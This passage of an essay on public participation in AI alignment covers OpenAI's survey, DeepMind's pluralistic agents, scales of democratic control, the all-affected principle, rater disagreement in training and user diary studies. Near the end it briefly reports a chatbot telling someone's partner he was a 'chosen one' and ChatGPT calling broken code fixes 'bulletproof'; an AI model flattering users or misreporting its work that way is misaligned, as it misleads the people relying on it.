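The second refusal is the better test of whether participants had power, because OpenAI and many of them disagreed about the rule itself. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who sees no harm in a single tailored leaflet may not have considered the effect of sending every voter in a country a different one. But OpenAI's staff weighed this argument on the participants' behalf. If the company had wanted participants to have power, it could have put the argument to them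 and let them decide again.

OpenAI also warns that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules high in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest rules, which users and developers can't override, and more influence over lower-level defaults, such as tone, which users can already change for themselves. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in, but reports no second survey.

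### AI agents that deliberate for people

A developer makes far more decisions than it could survey the public about, and some of them depend on information it won't publish. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose that AI agents take part on people's behalf. In their design, an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. A separate agent drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion.

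In early trials with simulated people, the agents agreed on written policies so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore gave them a budget to divide among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another. For privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

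Anthis and colleagues then ran 5,947 discussions in which they randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person had wanted. If the person would give priority $k$ a share of $p_k$ per cent and the group gives it $q_k$ per cent, the similarity is

$$S = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose someone wants to split the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

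Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Stating the numbers honestly worked better than exaggerating them. Speaking later in the discussion also helped, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better than those running on any of the four other models tested. Telling an agent to rely on logical argument instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

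These results count against the hope that agents would put people on an equal footing. Someone who knows to ask for a stubborn, talkative agent gets more than a neighbour with equally strong views who asks for a polite one. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's speaking turns, but they haven't tested this.

Next they tried the process with 746 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through three processes in random order: joining a discussion in person, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

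According to Anthis and colleagues, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The effects reported for the other two measures of satisfaction imply lower shares, about 58% when participants compared all three processes at the end and 40% when they gave ratings along the way. Direct participation was also unusual because it meant one person talking to four AI agents. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

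Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction, so more accurate agents may not close it. One participant reported feeling "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People who took part in person also changed their own budgets slightly more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for those who sent an agent. An agent can't change its view as the person might have, because it is based only on the interview.

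No organisation was bound to spend money as the groups decided, so the experiment measured how people felt about the process, not whether it gave them power. Anthis and colleagues think agents would be especially useful for decisions that involve confidential information, but the people represented couldn't check what their agents had done with it. They would also have to trust whoever supplied the agents. In the human experiment, a Google model acted as the representatives and also wrote the policy, which would be hard to defend if the policy concerned Google. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, not replace it.

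### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues have devised a scale for how far an organisation has handed over a decision. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving passes from the human to the machine. On their scale, power passes from a company or government to a democratic process, meaning one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage. The levels are:

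- L0: The company decides alone.
- L1: A democratic process gives advice, which the company interprets as it wishes.
- L2: The process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- L3: The rules are binding, as long as they are feasible and within the agreed subject.
- L4: Binding processes also begin automatically under set conditions, for example whenever the company is about to deploy a new model.
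- L5: The democratic system also decides when and how such processes take place.

For comparison, the table also includes two bodies that Meta set up. The Community Forums ask members of the public about AI policy, and the Oversight Board rules on disputed social media posts. Ovadya and colleagues rated these two bodies and Anthropic's public constitution, and the other ratings are based on their definitions.

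| Exercise | What outsiders contributed | Who had the last word | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Votes on principles | Anthropic | Between L0 and L1 |
| Meta's Community Forums | Advice on policy and products | Meta | L1 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Rankings of answers, with reasons | OpenAI's internal review | L1 |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Comments from invited experts | Anthropic | L0 |
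| Interviews with Claude users, 2026 | Hopes and fears about AI | Anthropic | L0 |
| Pluralistic agents, 2026 | Views for agents to argue | Nobody, as no real decision followed | None; L1 if a company used them for advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | Rulings | The board | L4 |

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions. The precedent is limited because Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy is not binding. Still, none of the exercises on model behaviour gave outsiders comparable authority over even a small set of rules.

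OpenAI could have reached L2 and kept its veto. It would have had to publish its grounds for rejecting a proposal before seeing the results, and have participants approve finished wording. This would have constrained the company a little, since it is harder to make a rejection fit grounds announced beforehand than to find grounds afterwards. A higher level isn't always better, though. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process may commit the company to a poor decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative.

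Unions also didn't always gain powers in the order the scale assumes. Swedish employers had to open negotiations before any significant change, similar to the automatic start at L4, but they still made the final decision, as at L1. A right to be heard on every significant change can be worth more than one binding vote on a minor question.

### Are these exercises legitimate, and are they needed?

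The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-authored the scale, calls attempts at pluralistic or collective alignment "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect" in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*. Any such attempt has to settle what counts as a value, whose values to consult, and how to measure and combine them. It also has to explain what makes those choices legitimate. In her talk of the same title, Kasirzadeh says that developers usually leave this explanation implicit, and that little justifies one choice over another. She fears "pluralistic washings", in which a project gathers some varied opinions without engaging with theories of democracy or pluralism.

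The two companies' exercises illustrate her point, since Anthropic asked for general principles and OpenAI asked for rankings of particular answers. PRISM and WeBuildAI suggest that the same people might have produced different rules under the other method.

Kasirzadeh recommends drawing on psychological theories, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. This could make the surveys more systematic, but it can't establish who has the authority to decide. Elections have a similar problem, because no voting rule is neutral. Voters accept this partly because the rules are set before the votes come in and their representatives can change them. Participants in these exercises couldn't change the method, and basing it on a better theory of values wouldn't have let them do so.

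Johannes Himmelreich, also a philosopher, objects to the very goal of having more people take part in more decisions about AI. In his 2023 paper *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which Ovadya and colleagues cite, he argues that wider participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimation and duplicates institutions that democracies already have. He adds that participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own, and that the public can have moral blind spots. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out and enforce collective decisions.

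Ovadya and colleagues partly answer the point about legitimation. They think the case for democratic control is strongest when a decision harms third parties who can't easily opt out, and when its effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. A chatbot's default tone hardly meets these conditions, but the decision to release a model that could help criminals attack hospitals plausibly does, because the patients never agreed to the risk.

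They also reply to the view that governments should simply regulate, arguing that companies know more about their systems and can act faster, that AI crosses borders, and that some governments are themselves undemocratic. These points show that regulation may leave gaps, but a survey that the company can ignore doesn't fill them. Himmelreich's preference for public institutions looks sound for the decisions that matter most.

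OpenAI's restructuring supports his view. The company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let it become a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, reports that they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, in its view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The attorneys general succeeded because they could refuse something OpenAI needed. However, they represented the public only indirectly, and the concessions don't give anyone a say in how ChatGPT answers questions.

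### Evaluators who can look inside

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders much better access than any survey participant had. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what the company calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

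Participants in OpenAI's survey saw only the prompts and answers that the company had selected. Evaluators can examine a system themselves and tell the public what they find, within the limits of their agreements. In this they resemble Norway's data shop stewards, whom workers elected, but no one elects the evaluators. They judge whether a model is dangerous, but have no mandate to say how much danger the public should accept or whose values the model should follow. Even when evaluators can examine a model and publish their findings, the company still decides whether to release it.

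### Could law or citizens' assemblies replace the union?

A citizens' assembly could have an evaluator's access and a better claim to speak for the public. Organisers choose its members by lot to match the population, and the members hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Audrey Tang, discusses assemblies amid a surge in demand for AI regulation. Frazier notes that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly has time to hear an objection, such as OpenAI's worry about political targeting, and decide whether it is convincing.

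Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants such deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published a white paper and made recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject. By September it was designing a toolkit for local assemblies. The campaign is at an early stage, and the toolkit would help communities form a view without obliging anyone to act on it.

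Unions could make employers listen because they lasted, had money and could disrupt production. An assembly's members cannot strike, and there may be nobody to check whether the company followed their advice after the assembly ends. A law modelled on Sweden's codetermination act could supply some of what they lack by requiring a developer to open its documents to an assembly before releasing a much more capable model, wait for the assembly's conclusions and respond to them publicly. Independent evaluators could help members understand the documents, and a permanent secretariat could follow up.

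Even so, the developer would make the final decision, as Swedish employers did, unless the statute gave the assembly or a regulator a veto. A national law would also have limited reach. The act covered workplaces in Sweden, so the people affected lived in the country whose legislature passed it. An American law could give Americans rights over an American company's model, but users in Kenya or India would depend on what their own governments could obtain. A global assembly might represent those users better, but no world legislature exists to enforce its conclusions.

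### Lowering resistance

Much about the company exercises fits earlier employers' aim of lowering resistance without giving up control. OpenAI says a key goal of its survey was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. Ovadya and colleagues want companies to give up power, yet they recommend democratic processes to them partly because these are cheaper than reacting to regulation, antitrust action or a loss of public trust. Anthis and colleagues judged their process mainly by satisfaction and perceived fairness, which measure whether people accept it. Peter and Devlin cite a warning that public participation gives large companies some political legitimacy while leaving their models centralised.

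The comparison is limited because participation at a workplace could win over many of the people who would use the system, whereas 1,000 survey participants are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and most of the rest have probably never heard of the survey. If the exercises lower anyone's resistance, they are more likely to do so among regulators and critics. OpenAI also gave those critics material to use against it by publishing its data and reporting the popular proposals it had turned down.

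The exercises so far are better described as research that the companies conducted fairly openly. OpenAI learned where its wording was unclear, and Anthropic found a principle worth adding. Either company could give participants some power by promising in advance to adopt whatever an informed and representative group decides about a few named rules.

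## Justice for affected communities when nearly everyone is affected

A representative group could gain binding power over a model's rules and still include nobody from the community those rules harm most. This is a problem for the justice argument, which can only be applied after working out whom the model affects and how badly. The union at Örebro could start from a staff list. A frontier model has users all over the world, and its output reaches people who never use it, so a full list of those it affects would include nearly everyone.

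### Who counts as affected

The argument's first premise is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who took it up in 1970, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had strange results. School decisions and zoning decisions affect different residents of the same city, so the electorate would have to change from one question to the next. A friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because those elections affect them so much.

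The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), found a circle in the principle:

1. Whom a decision affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.
2. What it turns out to be depends on who takes part in making it.
3. So nobody can choose the participants by first finding out whom the decision will affect.
4. The way out is to include everyone whom some possible decision might affect.
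5. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a tool that imitates voices. Scammers could use it to impersonate anyone who has ever left a voicemail, but those people would be no worse off if the developer shelved it. If the developer left them out of the decision because it would probably shelve the tool, it would be assuming the outcome before deciding.

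Goodin accepts the conclusion as an ideal, with people voting through representatives. But a developer can't use a principle that includes everybody to decide whom to invite. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, limits the principle to decisions that significantly affect a person's life. This excludes someone who occasionally sees an AI-written advertisement, but a frontier model may still significantly affect hundreds of millions of people.

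### Why severity differs from representation

Another response is to include everyone but give more influence to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal has one supporter with a great deal at stake and two opponents with very little. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one, so each person loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, all three pass.

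Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake works for three people, but it may not protect a small community inside a very large one. Suppose a safeguard would spare a million people a serious harm and slightly annoy the other 999 million users, who all vote against it. The million win only if each has more than 999 times as much at stake as each of the others.

Priority by severity avoids this result because it doesn't add up the small annoyances. The developer asks who stands to lose most and deals with their claim first, however many people would find the remedy a nuisance. Meg Young takes roughly this view in *Participatory AI*. She argues that people close to the risks don't claim to represent everyone, but their advice leads to specific changes that protect others too. A random sample of the public may dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake.

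One important advantage of random sampling is that a developer can't use it to pick a friendly community. If priority depends on the severity of harm, someone has to rank the harms, and people at risk of different harms may want opposite things. Someone whose former partner stalked her may want a chatbot to refuse all questions about tracking a phone, while someone caring for a parent with dementia may need the answer.

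### A million people in a sample of a thousand

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 people at random from a billion users, and a community of one million has a special reason to fear the model. The community makes up a thousandth of the users, so the sample will contain one member on average. The chance that it contains none is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The developer would need to sample about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including even one member, and that person could hardly represent the other 999,999.

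Larger minorities will appear in the sample but can still lose the vote. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the participants. All of its members support a rule that would protect them, and so do 40% of everyone else. Total support is 46% (10% plus 40% of the other 90%), so the rule fails to win a majority.

A consensus rule makes it even harder for the minority to obtain a protection it needs. Under the filter that Anthropic's researchers used, the protection would score 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40, far below the cut-off of 0.723, even if the filter treated this minority as a group. The minority needs the support of about 45% of the other participants under majority rule, but more than 72% under the filter. The filter does, however, help the minority to block a rule it dislikes.

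Other procedures give different results for the same opinions:

| Procedure | Support for the protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46% | Fails |
| Consensus filter with a cut-off of 0.723 | 0.40 | Fails |
| Half the seats for the minority, all votes equal | 70% | Passes |
| Half the seats for the minority, votes weighted to match the population | 46% | Fails |
| A separate panel of the minority | 100% | Passes if the developer has agreed to follow the panel |

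Oversampling a minority, or recruiting more of its members than its share of the population would give, has different effects depending on how the organisers count votes. If they weight the votes to match the population, they learn much more about what the minority thinks but give it no extra power. If they count every vote equally, the minority gains power, and the organisers have to justify giving a fifth of the population half the seats.

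A group veto would help in this example only if it covered the model's release, so that the group could delay it until the developer added the protection. Each additional veto would also make proposals less likely to pass. If 20 groups each had an independent 10% chance of blocking a proposal, only about 12% of proposals would survive. Someone would also have to decide which groups get a veto and who belongs to them.

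A separate panel lets an affected group set its own agenda. In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), queer researchers invited others in their field to examine bias bounties, in which companies reward outsiders for finding unfair behaviour in an AI system. The participants could question the bounties themselves instead of only looking for flaws. But queer people who work on AI are a small and unusual part of the queer population. A panel also needs its own organisers and budget, and if two panels disagree about a shared model, someone outside both has to decide.

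### How raters and their disagreements changed a model

Even a well-chosen sample may have little effect if the training method discards what its members said. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's behaviour depends on who rates its training examples and on what researchers do when the raters disagree.

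The study had 1,095 participants, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. An uncensored open model had written the answers, sometimes under instructions to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

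Some differences followed demographic lines. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are best read as differences in the odds of giving a higher rating. Members of each group also disagreed a good deal with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so even a single Black participant would represent the rest of that group poorly.

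Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on different subsets of the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White participants' ratings and those trained on Black participants' was almost as large, with the former scoring higher.

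A developer that chose its raters by these scores would drop the Black participants, the opposite of what the justice argument recommends. But the scores don't show that Black participants were worse judges of emotional awareness, because GPT-4o-mini's single standard for it may be closer to the White participants'.

The treatment of disagreement had larger effects. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model:

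| What the researchers kept | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, which complicates this conclusion because an average hides who disagreed with whom. The benefit seems to have come from counting every rater and how strongly they felt. Consistent with this, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Requiring unanimity did badly, perhaps partly because it left so few examples to train on. Even so, these results are a reason not to build training data only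 from what everyone accepts.

The study also found a trade-off between values. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced it by only 0.159. Emotional awareness improved about equally in both cases. Participants had rated a fifth of the emotionally aware answers as toxic.

Ali and colleagues tried to balance their sample, but they acknowledge that it had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. Although every prompt concerned gender, only 18 of the 1,095 participants gave "they" as their pronoun, far too few to train a model on their ratings. The study therefore had little data from some of the people most likely to be hurt by prejudice about gender.

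### Users, respondents and people who report

Dai's essay *Who is the public?* (2026) compares three groups that researchers might treat as the public: people who use AI, people who answer surveys or join studies, and people who report problems. The justice argument depends on which of these groups includes the people a model harms.

Public posts can show how AI affects its users without anyone having to recruit them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the trend by that October, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. In an OpenAI study, only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters, so a message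 count alone would have made these uses look minor. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, White and educated, and people who have never used ChatGPT have little reason to post on a forum about it.

Surveys can reach non-users, who often answer differently from users. At the workshop, Emma Pierson presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that listened only to its customers would miss this difference. However, researchers choose the survey questions, and a national sample, like a sample of users, represents small communities poorly.

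People who report problems decide for themselves what is worth reporting. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product could describe what happened to them. The organisers would look for patterns across the reports and act when they found one. Users' families and other non-users could also report problems, such as a chatbot spending two weeks telling someone's partner that he was a "chosen one".

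Collecting individual reports of harm partly solves a problem that value-sensitive designers had with indirect stakeholders, because people the designers overlooked can identify themselves. The reports can also reveal which groups are at risk. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, and later analysis of reports to the US vaccine-safety system showed that it mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US database of consumer complaints about financial companies. The companies must respond to each complaint, but as far as the researchers know, patterns in the complaints have never led to enforcement or legislation. A person who has lost money needs an answer to her own complaint, so a just system would both respond to individual complaints and act on the patterns in them.

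Some people will be much more likely than others to report harm. A woman may not know that an algorithm rejected her loan application. A victim of fake intimate images may know exactly what happened but not which model produced the images. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a centre that would pass reports of flaws to every company concerned. The centre is designed for researchers, but victims could use something similar.

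Who runs the reporting system also matters. A developer can fix its model but can also ignore the reports, while an outside body can't change the model but may be able to apply legal or public pressure. FairFare, a project that collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

### What participation costs the participants

Finding the people most at risk means asking them to do more work. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Pay affects who accepts the work, but the workshop participants weren't sure how. Ali and colleagues spent about $6,000 on participants' pay, or at most about $5.50 for each of the 1,095 people whose answers they kept. They expected the task to take 15 minutes, so the hourly rate was better, but the work included reading sexist and violent text from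 a model chosen for its lack of safety filters.

Projects to improve how AI represents marginalised people are hardest on the members of those groups who take part. *Provocation* (2024) points out that the work often exposes them to demeaning output about themselves. The model's owner then gains their expertise, usually without giving the community lasting control over the results.

Oversampling multiplies these requests. Suppose a developer recruits 500 people from the community of one million and 500 from the other 999 million users. Each community member is then 999 times as likely as anyone else to receive an invitation. If developers and universities ran 1,000 such studies a year, they would need 500,000 participants from the community, or one for every two members, compared with about one for every 2,000 other users. Developers could reduce the burden by sharing their findings and paying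 community organisations to handle requests.

Data workers, such as InstructGPT's contractors, have a different complaint. They help build AI systems but normally follow instructions they had no part in writing. *The Right to AI* treats producing data as a separate ground for having a say, alongside democratic legitimacy and social justice. The philosopher Laura Valentini's reasoning about Brexit, summarised by Fung and Gray, supports this approach. As a non-citizen living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she had helped sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and not just because the result affected her. A data worker could make the same claim on a developer. Fair pay would meet part of it, but on Valentini's reasoning the worker should also have some influence over how the arrangement changes, such as a role in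 writing the rating instructions.

### When a say is the wrong remedy

Several philosophers doubt that being affected is what matters most. Joseph Carens argues that the most important questions about immigration are about what to decide, not who should take part in deciding. Anna Stilz points out that a minority such as the Navajo may vote in a larger society and still lack the numbers to defend their interests, as the group with 46% support did. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms the important interests of people who have no influence over it, something may be wrong, but a vote may not be the best remedy.

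The case for participation is strongest when the right answer depends on what the affected people want. For example, deaf viewers might prefer captions that appear sooner or captions with fewer mistakes, and no expert can settle that for them. It also helps if the affected people are easy to find and have time to take part.

Rights are better when nobody should have to persuade a majority. A woman refused a loan by an algorithm needs to know the reason and be able to appeal, whether or not people like her helped to design the system. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for studying AI governance, separates duties that a law gives to an agency from rights that it gives to affected people. If an agency does a poor job of its duty to check for bias, the woman may have no way to enforce that duty, but she could use a right of appeal herself. Rights also avoid the circle that Goodin found,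 because she can claim one after the harm occurs, even if nobody predicted that she would be affected. Goodin's own position leaves room for such rights. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that the scope of what people vote on should be limited, even though the range of people who vote could ideally be unlimited.

Compensation suits losses that money can repair, such as wages that went unpaid because of a faulty algorithm. It is a poor substitute for consent when a company can foresee a serious harm, because the company could then treat the harm as a cost of doing business.

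Sometimes the just decision is not to build the system. If an app makes fake nude pictures of a woman, a seat on its design panel wouldn't help her, because no version of the app would be acceptable to her. Participation can also lead to a decision not to build, if participants are allowed to reject the system. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* notes that public input has sometimes led to the rejection of proposals that a community didn't support.

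Data centres show how this might work for frontier models. Their neighbours may never use the models that run there, but they live with the construction and the demand for power and land. Dai reports that in national polls, new data centres are about as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants, or more so. A company can't easily list everyone its chatbot affects, but the residents near a data centre are easy to identify, and they have local officials who decide on zoning and utilities. Residents can demand safeguards or a share of the revenue, or press those officials to refuse permission.

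## What participants know, and whether the argument needs moral truth

Someone who lives beside a proposed data centre can tell the developer facts about the setting, such as that the access road floods every spring. She can also express preferences, such as wanting a new park more than a cut in her taxes, and moral judgements, such as that it is unfair to put a second data centre in a neighbourhood that already has one.

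The knowledge argument, that participants know things designers need and can't learn otherwise, works differently for facts, preferences and fairness. The developer can inspect the road, so it needs the resident mainly to learn that there is something to inspect. She is the best authority on her own preferences, though not a perfect one, since some participants in WeBuildAI and PRISM made choices that didn't match their stated priorities. Her neighbours may disagree with her about what is fair, and living nearby doesn't make her right, so the developer has to weigh her reasons. But she may have noticed a wrong that nobody at the company considered.

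Alignment researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The sample likely favored research on preferences, because they collected the papers by following citations to four influential works on training models with human feedback. The distinction still matters, because a smoker may want a cigarette and also think that shops shouldn't sell them. A developer that only observes his choices will learn that he wants cigarettes but not that he objects to their sale.

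### Situated knowledge and standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers have worked out the most detailed account of why some people know things that others miss. Their central concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, which reflects the particular perspective of the knower. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) wanted to keep both the idea that everything people know depends on their history and position and "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

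Haraway wrote in *Situated Knowledges* that "only the god trick is forbidden", meaning the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. She also opposed relativism. A person who declares all views equally right is likewise claiming to stand outside them all. A partial view can still be mistaken. A driver and a wheelchair user see the same crossing from different positions, but the driver is wrong if he thinks it has a ramp when it doesn't.

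Standpoint theorists add that some positions are better than others for answering certain questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, they advocated beginning scientific enquiry from women's lived experience, particularly of caring work. Roughly, the reasoning is that people with little power have to understand both their own lives and the rules others make for them, while the rule-makers can manage without understanding the people who live under those rules. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, called her version "strong objectivity". On her view, researchers become more objective by examining their shared assumptions, starting from the lives of people those assumptions serve badly, rather than by claiming to be neutral.

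So standpoint theorists can't consistently hold that all views are equally right, and they don't hold that oppressed people are always right either. The philosopher Alison Wylie writes in *Why Standpoint Matters* that all sides of a contentious debate agree that a workable standpoint theory must not assume that all members of a social group share some essence, or claim that people in a marginal position "automatically know more, or know better". Marginalized people have to reach the better understanding through reflection, usually with others.

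It isn't enough for a developer to recruit one person from each demographic group, because members of a group differ and may never have thought about the question. A workshop in which people compare experiences is more likely to produce a standpoint than a survey that each person answers alone.

It also limits how long the knowledge argument applies. If people can reach a standpoint by reflection, designers who listen carefully may eventually reach it too, and the argument then gives them no reason to keep involving the participants. In practice, designers would still need to consult them again, because circumstances change and people who have missed something once are poor judges of whether they are still missing it. But this is a weaker case than one for giving participants a permanent role in the design process.

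### What a rater's choice leaves out

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues applied situated knowledge to RLHF in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024). They define a situation as a user, an AI system and their surrounding context at a particular time, and argue that values vary between situations in three ways.

People may interpret a value differently. One person may think a fair rule leaves the worst-off as well off as possible, while another thinks it treats like cases alike. People who interpret a value the same way may still need different means to achieve it. To protect the worst-off, a bank should mainly avoid approving loans that borrowers can't repay, whereas a hospital should mainly avoid missing an illness. People may also rank values differently, as when they disagree about how much offensive speech to tolerate for the sake of free expression.

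A choice between two answers records none of this. Arzberger and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a rater who asks a model for advice about stress. One answer offers practical ways of coping and the other offers sympathy. The rater is very stressed at the time, wants comfort and picks the sympathetic answer. The reward model learns to score sympathy above practical advice, and the language model starts to offer sympathy to people who wanted a plan.

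With thousands of raters, moods would partly cancel out, but the average would still reflect the mix of situations among the raters, which may differ from the mix among users and may not suit any individual user. The rater's click also combines a fact (she is under acute stress), a preference (she wants comfort now) and perhaps a moral view (an adviser should acknowledge distress before trying to fix it). A developer who sees only the click can't tell which of these to generalise from.

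Arzberger and colleagues suggest that raters record their reasons and circumstances along with their choices, that developers train several reward functions instead of one, and that finished models adapt to the people using them. A model could adapt by personalising its answers, but it might then tell people only what they already believe. It could instead look for principles that people with different values can all accept, but this may be impossible on the most divisive questions.

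The first suggestion is difficult because no form could capture every factor in a situation. Arzberger and colleagues include mood, culture, religion and much else, and they call the number of factors nearly infinite. Trying to record them all would also mean collecting a good deal of sensitive information. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that developers also have to learn from users during use, because a real situation exists only then.

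### Two weeks of misalignment diaries

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what users notice when a language model's response doesn't fit the situation, and what they would like to do about it. They recruited 12 researchers through their own academic networks, from fields including machine learning, design, communication studies and the humanities. All 12 used language models as research assistants, though some were beginners. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of such moments, noting what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped.

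The participants then met in four workshops of three people each. One workshop was in person and three were online, and each lasted about three hours. Participants discussed why the episodes in their diaries had mattered and which values were at stake. The facilitators deliberately gave them no list of values, which avoids the fault that Le Dantec and colleagues found in value-sensitive design. Next, each group described how it would like to work with a model, and its members picked photographs as metaphors and sketched interface controls. As with UTOPIA's mock-ups, the purpose was to draw out what people know but find hard to put into words.

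Many of the diary entries concerned plain errors, such as invented authors and quotations. Others were harder to spot. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for help with a study's procedures for handling distress, and the model suggested that the study failed to respect the lived experience of people in the middle of a mental health crisis by not involving them. A third complained that ChatGPT kept calling its code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. A few participants reported no misalignment.

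Most participants who tried to correct the model rewrote their prompts, but one participant had no interest in learning tricks for doing this. When asked what was at stake, the groups named research values such as integrity and reliability, and personal values such as sustainability and respect.

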